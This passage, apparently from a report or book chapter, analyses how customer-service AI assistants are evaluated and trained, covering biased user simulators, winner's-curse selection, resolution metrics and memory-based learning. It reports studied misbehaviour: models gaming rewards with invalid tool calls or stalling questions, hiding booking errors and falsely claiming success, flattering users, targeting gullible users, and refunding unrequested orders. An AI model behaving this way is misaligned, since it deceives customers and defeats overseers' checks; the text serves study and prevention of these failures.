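Simulated satisfaction matters most for choosing between replies. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that participants had rated. Its overall score was too high by 18% of the scale, and its score for how human the assistant seemed was too high by 55%. tau-bench's automatic check can't replace satisfaction ratings, since participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. If a simulator overrated every draft equally, the ranking would still be right, but it could be wrong if the simulator overrated some drafts more than others.

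Chen found that after a sales pitch, 45% of real customers' messages weighed the offer, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the two groups hardly differed. An assistant that picked replies with this simulator would therefore pitch too often. After reassurance, the type of reply closest to the vague promise in draft B, 40% of real messages and 30% of simulated ones showed resistance. This also suggests that simulated customers are too receptive, but with 67 cases the difference could be chance.

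Newer models don't all err in the same direction. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined public chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, did so after 27.1% of each. Luna's pushback depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a false belief, Luna objected 58% of the time and real users 12%, so Luna often argued against the belief it was supposed to hold. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements much as people do, but objected far more often overall. If this carries over to customer service, a simulator like Luna would make agreeing with a customer's mistaken belief in a 60-day limit look riskier than it is, because real customers would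 mostly let it pass.

Better prompts have not solved the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators, some features improved, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This nearly eliminated its average error, but the simulator did not reproduce which customers lose interest, and it became too reluctant when playing people who had gone on to buy.

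Training simulators on real conversations works better. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 87,677 technical-support chats from a telecom company. Volunteers from the company found whole conversations from the best model, which has half a billion parameters, almost as realistic as genuine ones. They found those from GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't trained on the chats, much less realistic. A classifier could still tell the best model's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy, so single conversations can look realistic even when the collection as a whole doesn't match real customers. *OdysSim* (2026) describes another purpose-trained model, whose reactions to the assistant on tau-bench tasks were close to people's. Some leading assistant models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the weakest simulators, presumably because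 they were trained to be agreeable.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether more realistic simulators produce better assistants. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulators, and 283 people compared the results on writing tasks. Training with a model that merely played a user brought no gain, since people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. Writing tasks are very different from customer service, but this is direct evidence that the choice of simulator affects the quality of the assistant that real users get.

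### Why the winning draft disappoints

Even a simulator with no bias at all gives too rosy a picture of the draft that wins. Take ten drafts, each of which would truly satisfy 70% of customers. The simulator's score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so most scores fall between 65% and 75%. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking draft therefore scores

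70 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 77.7%

on average, and it still satisfies 70%. The score comes out high because the draft won, and it won partly because its error was favourable. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. In a 1969 sale of leases in Alaska, cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest to $370 million.

The overstatement grows with the number of drafts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, so the overstatement here would be about 5 and 9 points. An error of 5 points is also optimistic for a live chat, because the simulator would have to play each draft 84 times to bring the error from chance alone down to that size (√(0.7 × 0.3/84) = 0.05). With ten plays per draft, the best of the ten drafts would score about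 90% on average.

So far the customer has lost nothing, because the drafts are equally good and only the forecast is wrong. That changes when the simulator misjudges one kind of reply more than the others. Suppose nine drafts are clear answers, as before, and the tenth is a vague promise that also satisfies 70% of customers. If the promise's score has an error of 10 points instead of 5, it ranks first 24% of the time, rather than the 10% expected if all ten drafts had the same error, because its scores vary more widely.

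A consistent error does more damage. Suppose the vague promise satisfies only 60% of real customers, but simulated customers believe it, so its scores average 80%, with the usual 5-point error. It then wins about 67% of the time. The winning draft scores 81% on average but satisfies only 63% of real customers. Picking a draft at random would satisfy 69%, so the search makes the service worse even though the scores predict an improvement. Generating more drafts wouldn't help if some of the new ones were also vague promises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the true reward can rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger.

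Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a new version if it scored better on a small test set, and then checked the outcome on 600 separate questions. The final test scores overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries by topic, scores on the 16-question test rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy didn't improve. These tests had known right answers. A shop that scores updates with simulated customers has the same problem, and its scores also include the simulator's errors.

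### What reduces the error

Averaging the results of several simulators helps more when they make different mistakes. If four simulators have independent errors of 5 points, their average has an error of 2.5 points, which cuts the overstatement from 7.7 points to about 3.8. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the overstatement falls only to about 6.1. Their errors probably do correlate, because most such models learned to be helpful through similar training. Chen found the same lack of resistance in simulators based on Claude and on DeepSeek. Using different kinds of simulator is more informative. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with a role-playing model gained 20 points on a 100-point scale when tested with that model, but only 12 when tested with the simulator trained on real users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that assistants trained with a very predictable simulator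 kept earning more reward while their results with a different simulator rose and then fell. Training with a more varied simulator reduced the problem.

Calibration compares the simulator's predictions with real conversations that weren't used to build it. The shop could take 400 past chats in which the assistant made a vague promise, have the simulator predict customer satisfaction, and subtract its average overestimate from future scores for such replies. If about 60% of those customers were satisfied, the real rate is uncertain by about 2.4 points, which is precise enough to detect a 20-point bias. Each kind of reply needs its own correction, and preferably each group of customers does too, since a simulator can be right on average but wrong about particular replies or groups. Seshadri and colleagues found an average gap between simulated and real success rates of 11.7 points for speakers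 of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Old chats can also mislead if the assistant made vague promises mainly when it had no good answer, because customers may have been unhappy about the problem rather than the wording.

The shop can address the random part of the error by holding back conversations for a final check. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 questions they had not used in the selection. This removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, and confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

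A penalty for uncertainty lowers the scores of drafts on which simulators disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a well-chosen penalty beats taking the highest score. In the example of the noisy vague promise, subtracting each draft's standard deviation from its score reduces the promise's share of wins from 24% to about 12%, close to the fair 10%. The penalty doesn't help with the promise that every simulator overrates by 20 points, because the simulators don't disagree about it.

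With a separate judge, the model that plays the customer doesn't also grade the result. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists faults that make this worthwhile, including simulated users who approve broken work or excuse one assistant's errors. If a shop builds its simulated customers from old complaints, they can also inherit a distrust of the old assistant that no new version can overcome. But judges have biases too. In Veyret and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini as judge rated the customers in several models' conversations as more coherent than real customers. Salesforce recommends calibrating evaluators and watching them for drift. Even a well-calibrated judge can't tell from a simulated transcript whether the money arrived.

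Restricting which drafts can be tried is the remedy that depends least on the simulator. If the workflow separates the decision from the tone, as described above, the drafts can differ only in wording. In the kettle case, every draft must state that the shop sent $60 on 5 April and that the bank should credit it by 12 April. The software check on amounts and dates rejects Draft B before any simulated customer sees it. A biased simulator could still lead the system to pick a clumsy or gushing reply, but not a refund the policy forbids. However, the software may miss an extra promise in a draft that also contains the right facts. The restriction doesn't help with updates meant to change decisions, such as a new rule for late parcels, so those updates need release tests on real customers as well.

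## What the assistant is rewarded for

In the kettle case, the customer's five-star rating doesn't show whether the shop owed the refund. A learning system's reward is the score it is trained to raise, and training strengthens any behavior that raises that score, whether or not the designers intended it. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. A common form is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests.

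### What each signal misses

A refund desk can collect at least six signals.

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How the customer felt when the survey came | Whether the decision was right, and everyone who ignored the survey |
| Thumbs up | Approval of a single reply | Problems that appear later |
| No further contact | Silence | Customers who gave up, or who phoned instead |
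| Resolution | Thanks or silence after an answer, depending on the definition | Much the same as the row above |
| Refund cost | Money paid out | Whether the shop owed it |
| Human correction | An employee's change to a reply or decision | Conversations that no employee read |

If the customer had believed the assistant's miscount on 5 April and closed the chat, the shop would have recorded no further contact, probably a resolution, and a refund cost of zero. Three of the six signals would therefore have counted a wrongful refusal as a success. Only a bad rating, a thumbs down or a review by an employee who happened to read the transcript would have counted against the assistant.

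Ratings also depend on things unrelated to the answer. The student newspaper WSN (2026) reports that participants in a 240-person New York University study rated a chatbot's slower replies as more useful, although the text was identical. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes a similar result from tests of Fin, Intercom's customer-service assistant. A system trained on ratings could therefore get higher ones by pausing, or by writing longer answers that take more time to appear.

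### Confirmed and assumed resolutions

Resolution, like a rating, depends on how customers behave after the last answer, though it sounds more objective. Intercom charges its clients $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. According to Intercom's pricing page, a resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who simply leaves therefore counts as an assumed resolution, and Intercom bills for it. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person, but the experiments on tone showed that models miss much of the frustration in short replies.

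Other rules make the count stricter. Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't count conversations that end with an unanswered question from Fin. The exception is when a client has Fin collect details before a handover. If a customer asks for a person but then goes quiet instead of supplying those details, the conversation still counts as resolved.

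The deduction works only within one conversation, so it misses a customer who sends an email three days later, as *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel after* (2026), a post on Intercom's forum, points out. In another post, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), a client reports that many of its assumed resolutions were not real, usually with complex or personal queries. Even confirmed resolutions can be wrong. In *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, forum user aestandante (2026) complained that Fin closes the chat when customers write "ok" or "got it" before they have finished. Intercom's support staff replied that this was expected behaviour. These reports show that such errors occur, but not how often.

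The definition matters more once a company uses it to train a model. Fin's website describes the goal as an assistant that "learns from every successful resolution". Intercom built the first version of its own model, Fin Apex 1.0, from a model whose weights are public. According to VentureBeat, Intercom then trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely, and based the scores on real resolution outcomes.

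Customers' reactions affect the weights only indirectly, however. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, described the process on the podcast Chain of Thought before Apex came out. A separate model learns to estimate whether an answer resolved the customer's query. The reward combines its estimates with scores for length and formatting and ratings from other language models. Training takes place offline. Intercom then tests each candidate on past cases, including some where clients reported invented facts, and finally runs an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of real customers and compares the results. Reid sees little need for anything faster, because customer service changes from month to month, not from day to day. By contrast, the model that searches the help articles learns heavily from customers' confirmations.

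Reid calls confirmed resolutions "hard" and assumed ones "soft". There are about 30 to 40 hard resolutions for every 100 soft ones, so most resolutions are assumed. In its A/B tests, Intercom checks that soft resolutions rise, that hard ones don't fall and that the ratio between them stays roughly constant. It does this to avoid building what Reid calls a "deflection machine", an assistant that gets rid of customers without helping them.

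The ratio matters because the resolution rate can rise when customers give up. Suppose that of 100 customers, 18 confirm that they got their answer (hard resolutions), 50 leave silently (soft resolutions) and 32 ask for more help. The resolution rate is 68%. A new version makes it harder to reach a person, and 6 of the 32 give up and leave silently. The resolution rate rises to 74% and there are still 18 hard resolutions, but the ratio of hard to soft drops from 36% to 32%.

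Even this check can pass a change that doesn't improve the answers, such as slowing replies, which Reid found tends to raise hard resolutions as well as soft ones. Intercom does not seem to have exploited this effect, since it advertises Apex 1.0 as faster than its competitors, with replies in 3.7 seconds.

By Intercom's figures, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* adds that one large gaming client's rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Both figures count silent customers as successes. Fin's product page credits the current version, Apex 2.0, with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations, or invented facts. These are still the vendor's own numbers, but they are more informative because a model that merely drove customers away would not produce them. Nothing in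 these accounts shows Fin hacking its reward, though the definitions show where a less carefully tested assistant could.

Intercom now also charges for a handover to staff if the client has built it into a procedure, under pricing that Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) announced in March. This weakens the financial reason to keep customers away from staff, although Intercom still earns nothing when a customer simply asks for a person.

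### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, the coding tool mentioned earlier, uses people's reactions to update a model's weights within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trains this model, Composer, which edits code and runs commands for programmers. Cursor uses live feedback because of the problem with simulated customers described in the previous section, since a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

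Each cycle begins with the version of Composer currently in service. Cursor's software records how programmers respond to it and converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) into rewards. The training system then calculates how to adjust all the weights. Before release, Cursor tests the new version to make sure nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so programmers can get a new version several times a day.

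The speed is meant to let the model learn from feedback on its current behaviour rather than on an earlier version's. Training on older data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Programmer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
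| Delay before a reply | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no underlying rates, sample sizes or margins of error, so the practical benefit is hard to judge. The first measure is still better than most in customer service, because a programmer who keeps an edit for days has had time to find out whether it works.

Composer also learned two reward hacks. One involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

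The second hack involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the quality of Composer's edits, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer a question. Such questions are often useful, which makes this hack harder to spot than a broken command. Suppose that a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If an edit has probability p of being good, its expected score is

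p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

so asking beats editing whenever p is below one half, however clear the request was. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated, and its engineers found that nothing in it ever reversed the incentive. Their monitoring showed the share of replies with edits falling steeply, and they changed the reward to stabilise it.

A refund desk could easily recreate both problems. If it dropped every conversation with a payment software error, the assistant would benefit from causing errors in difficult cases. If it ignored conversations that ended with an unanswered question, the assistant could avoid a bad score by asking the customer for another photo of the lid.

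### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and computes rewards. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, whereas real users want their work done and will object. Each attempted hack therefore helps reveal a flaw that Cursor can fix.

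The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want. Both hacks occurred because it didn't. In the second case, users' reactions didn't correct the model through the reward, and engineers had to notice the problem in a separate statistic. Programming also suits the argument better than customer service does, because programmers can run the code and delete what fails. A customer asking for a refund can't see the payment system, may not know the policy and sometimes benefits from the assistant's mistake.

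An older experiment tests what happens when users can't or don't object. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Another model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations stood in for a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth for a thumbs down. Training on these produced a new version, which then held the next round of conversations. The experiment covered four situations:

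- In therapy-style chats, users wanted approval for harmful habits such as gambling. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to hide it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political chats, users revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

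The booking chats are closest to customer service. Users who heard about a booking error tended to leave bad feedback, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. At other times it carried on without mentioning the error, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. A refund assistant could similarly tell a customer that their money is on its way after the payment has failed. The customer might then give it five stars and learn a week later that the refund had failed.

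In the first round of experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible. The model received background notes on each user, and the notes on susceptible users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still treating the other 98% properly.

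The model learned to identify susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to use that difference to tell the two groups apart. In another variant, both groups opened the conversation identically, so the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

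This is a problem for Cursor's argument, because the users the model harmed were the ones who gave it good feedback. Their ratings would have looked like an improvement in an A/B test. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal much either. Scores often barely moved after training, and in the 2% case they matched the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those scores would have believed the remedy had worked.

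The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to screen conversations before training and reject harmful ones. Williams and colleagues compared four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly best. In the booking chats, screening stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The screening model often failed to flag this, even though its input included the error and its instructions explicitly covered hidden errors.

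The experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The booking tool always failed, no real people took part, and the models were small even for 2024. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also tiny by 2026 standards. Better models may not be safer in this respect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes larger models' greater sycophancy to their skill at inferring what the user believes.

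Later work with real users supports part of the finding, though the effect was much milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn the "Love" reactions that users can add to messages. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training, and the aggressively trained version sometimes repeated the word. Messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often earned the reaction before, so the chatbot learned an empty habit from real feedback. Limiting the weight of the user signal kept the problem in check but did not remove it.

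Replacing customers with an automated judge does not necessarily solve this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined scoring rules that equated courtesy or support with agreeing with the user, avoiding conflict or correcting less. Training on these rules could make models more sycophantic. Rules for customer-service assistants usually reward courtesy too, so they need to explicitly give polite corrections full marks.

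Training may also teach a model to pay attention to the scoring itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read that the grader preferred one coding style while the user or OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and the other copy read the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows how far the model follows the grader. This difference tended to grow as the original training went on, while the model's preference among the other authorities changed much less.

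The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Its belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept that promise far more in the late version than in the early one. These were coding tasks on unreleased versions of an older model, so the result is little help in estimating how common the problem is at a refund desk. But it supports checking conversations that the assistant has no reason to think anyone will score.

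Cursor's argument therefore works best for failures that users notice quickly and dislike. A refund desk can catch more failures by asking for a rating after 12 April, when the money should have arrived, because a false promise will then get a bad score. Waiting doesn't help when the customer never learns of the mistake or is happy about it.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's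 memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

Invented numbers show how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Say a user holds a false belief. An accurate reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while an agreeable but wrong reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the totals are

accurate: 0.9 − 0.5w  agreeable: 0.5 + 0.4w

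The accurate reply wins as long as w is below about 0.44. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 doesn't change which reply wins, but raising it to 0.5 does.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

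The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

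This case both supports and weakens Cursor's argument. Real use exposed the problem within days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. But real users had also helped cause the problem with their ratings, and had approved the update in the A/B test. This was a scheduled update to a general chatbot, whereas in a loop that releases a new version every five hours, two days of monitoring would cover about ten updates, and engineers would have to work out which of them caused the problem.

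### Putting a price on refunds

A shop that worries about generous refunds might subtract their cost from the rating:

reward = rating − λ × cost

Here λ (lambda) is the number of stars the shop would give up to save one dollar. Suppose customers give 4.8 stars when they get a refund, whether or not the shop owed it. They give 2.5 when the assistant rightly refuses and 1.5 when it wrongly refuses. For a refund of C dollars, the rewards are:

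| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refund not due | 4.8 − λC | 2.5 |
| Refund due | 4.8 − λC | 1.5 |

With λ = 0, the assistant earns more by paying everybody. To make refusal the better choice when the refund isn't due, λC must be greater than 4.8 − 2.5 = 2.3. To make payment the better choice when it is due, λC must be less than 4.8 − 1.5 = 3.3. Both decisions come out right only if

2.3/C < λ < 3.3/C.

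| Refund | Lowest λ | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.115 | 0.165 |
| $40 | 0.0575 | 0.0825 |
| $60 (the kettle) | 0.038 | 0.055 |

The ranges don't overlap, so no single λ works for even two of these amounts. If the shop picks 0.07, which suits $40, the assistant learns to pay every $20 claim, valid or not. It also learns to refuse the kettle refund, because paying earns 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6 and refusing earns 1.5. A single λ can work only if the largest refund is less than 1.43 times the smallest.

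The shop could avoid this by subtracting a fixed 2.8 stars for every refund, whatever its size. With these ratings, the assistant would then make the right decision each time, but only because customers with a valid claim are angrier about a refusal than those without one. A pushy customer who is owed nothing might give 1 star if refused, while a patient one who is owed a refund might give 3. Refunding either of them earns 4.8 − 2.8 = 2, so the assistant refunds the pushy customer and refuses the patient one. No single deduction would correct both decisions, because it would have to be more than 3.8 for the pushy customer and less than 1.8 for the patient one.

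Ratings and costs don't show whether a refund is due. The shop could add a heavy penalty for wrong decisions, but to apply it, the software would have to compare the delivery date with the 30-day policy. If it can do that during training, it can also do it before every payment. The penalty would only make wrong payments less likely, whereas a check in the payment software blocks those that break the rule.

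Eligibility therefore belongs in a fixed rule outside the reward, like the $100 limit. Learning then affects only the wording, as in the workflow that separates the decision from the tone. The shop should also compare ratings only among customers who got the same decision. A clear refusal that averages 2.9 stars then scores better than a vague one that averages 2.5, and turning refusals into payments doesn't increase the assistant's reward.

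The rule still needs some facts from the conversation. The database records the delivery date, but not whether the lid arrived cracked or the customer dropped it. If the assistant makes that judgement and learns from ratings, the ratings can reward it for recording "arrived cracked" too readily, and the rule will then approve the refund. The shop can reduce this risk by assessing the photographs in a separate step that doesn't learn from ratings, and by having employees review a random sample of claims.

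## Learning from remembered conversations

An assistant can pick up bad habits from ratings without any training if it stores notes on past conversations, including their ratings, and uses those notes when a similar case comes up.

### From a conversation to a note

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, put the mechanism in one line. The memory M = {E₁, …, Eₙ} holds one short lesson E for each past conversation and its feedback, and M(x) stands for the few lessons that best match a new message x. The reply is

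y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the frozen model and the square brackets mean that the two texts are joined. The same question can get a different answer next week because the notes have changed.

Suppose the refund desk's assistant sums up the kettle conversation in the undated note described earlier: "Customer said the parcel came late. Paid the refund. Five stars." The search would retrieve this note for any similar complaint, so the model's input would include an example in which paying the refund seemed to work.

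*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. First, the note may cover situations in which the original conversation doesn't justify the lesson. The kettle conversation justifies a refund when the customer is within 30 days of delivery, but the note covers anyone who mentions a late parcel. If 100 such customers write and only 40 are within the limit, an assistant that follows the note wrongly refunds the other 60. Second, the note may keep the condition, but the model applies the lesson too widely anyway.

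### When the best-rated action is wrong

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when a model's memory favours an action that the current request doesn't call for. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the model saw six past interactions, three successful and three failed, followed by a new request.

In one service case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory listed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy. It included a record of a customer who asked about returns, received a refund she hadn't requested and gave a score of 99 out of 100. When a new customer asked only what the exchange policy was, the model refunded her latest order and cited the 99.5% as its reason. In a medical case, it advised someone with a gunshot wound in the chest to rest and breathe deeply, because earlier patients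 had given low scores when told to go to the emergency room.

Shao and colleagues report such harmful shortcuts in more than 60% of cases for leading models of the time, and in none when the models had no memory. The 60% doesn't hold for every model, as the counts from one run show:

| Harmful shortcuts | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 14 of 40 |
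| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 23 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 39 of 40 |
| All seven models | 80% | 90% | 71% | 31% | 68% |

Customer service had the worst results, and even GPT-5 failed most of those cases. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger or crime triggers a model's safety training, which overrides the memory. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 told a shooting victim to call emergency services even though such advice had received low scores. A question about exchanges contains no obvious danger or crime to trigger that training.

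However, these main results came from hand-written memories, which were probably far more lopsided than a real shop's would be. The service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and it contained no exchange policy for the model to quote. The experiment therefore shows that models follow a badly biased memory, but it doesn't measure how often real conversations would produce one.

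### The refund before the collapse

Shao and colleagues also let a memory build up by itself. In a simulation of 100 rounds, Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent. An evaluator's score and comments on each reply went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests.

The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

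Suppose, to see how one note can have such a large effect, that the search retrieves the three most similar notes and the model grants a refund if at least two of them describe a well-rated refund. One such note, perhaps from a valid claim, isn't enough to change the decision, but a second leads the model to grant refunds in all similar cases. Each payment adds another well-rated refund to the memory. Refusals become rare, so the assistant collects little evidence that refusing was right.

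The simulation is weaker evidence than its dramatic result suggests. It used only ten test requests, so one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points. The scoring instructions in the paper come from a sales test, in which a drone buyer gives a high score only if the seller lies about the drone. It is therefore unclear how the evaluator scored service replies, or whether ordinary customers' ratings would have led to the same collapse.

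Other declines can be slow. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates that an agent losing 1% of its safety compliance with each update would retain about 60% after 50 updates (0.99⁵⁰). This is arithmetic, not a measurement, but it shows why comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline. A monthly check could catch a slow decline but find a sudden one weeks too late.

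### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Remembered lessons can cause trouble even without misleading ratings. Zhao and colleagues studied agents that operate websites or plan tasks in a simulated household, and let them collect lessons from harmless tasks only. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how many the agents carried out with and without the lessons.

On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 17% of requests when it had no lessons and 23% when it had them. GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 50%. A six-point rise in a single model could be chance, but compliance rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests.

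The lessons also make the input longer, which can itself affect a model's behaviour. To rule out length as the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra wording in the instructions of the same average length. They ran this test on a second memory system, which adds lessons as the agent works, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Harmful BrowserART requests carried out | No memory | With lessons | With padding |
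|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

Padding had little effect, so the content of the lessons must account for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to memories that show the agent how to act, but not when to decline. Three annotators examined cases where adding lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one household case, a lesson recommended finding and activating "key components such as lighting". When asked to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this lesson and planned to do so.

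In some of these cases, the lessons taught the agent the correct output format rather than making it less cautious, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to do. This explained up to 17% of the browser cases and up to 39% of the household ones, depending on the model.

Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. In the household tests with Qwen3-14B, agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons at a time did consistently worse than those that retrieved one or three. The problem persisted as agents gained experience. Over more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's compliance with harmful web requests rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

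Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After learning from 50 programming problems, it solved 60% of them instead of 46%. But it refused only 54.4% of requests to write malicious software, compared with 99.4% before. (They also tested agents that retrain their own weights or reorganise their workflow, which the next section covers.)

Customers will rarely ask a refund desk for malicious software, so these percentages don't carry over. The proposed cause might still apply, because a shop's notes would mostly describe things the assistant did, such as paying a refund, sending a replacement or changing an address. If the shop stores only conversations that ended well, the memory will contain few justified refusals. The assistant could then be too quick to change the address on an order that doesn't belong to the person asking.

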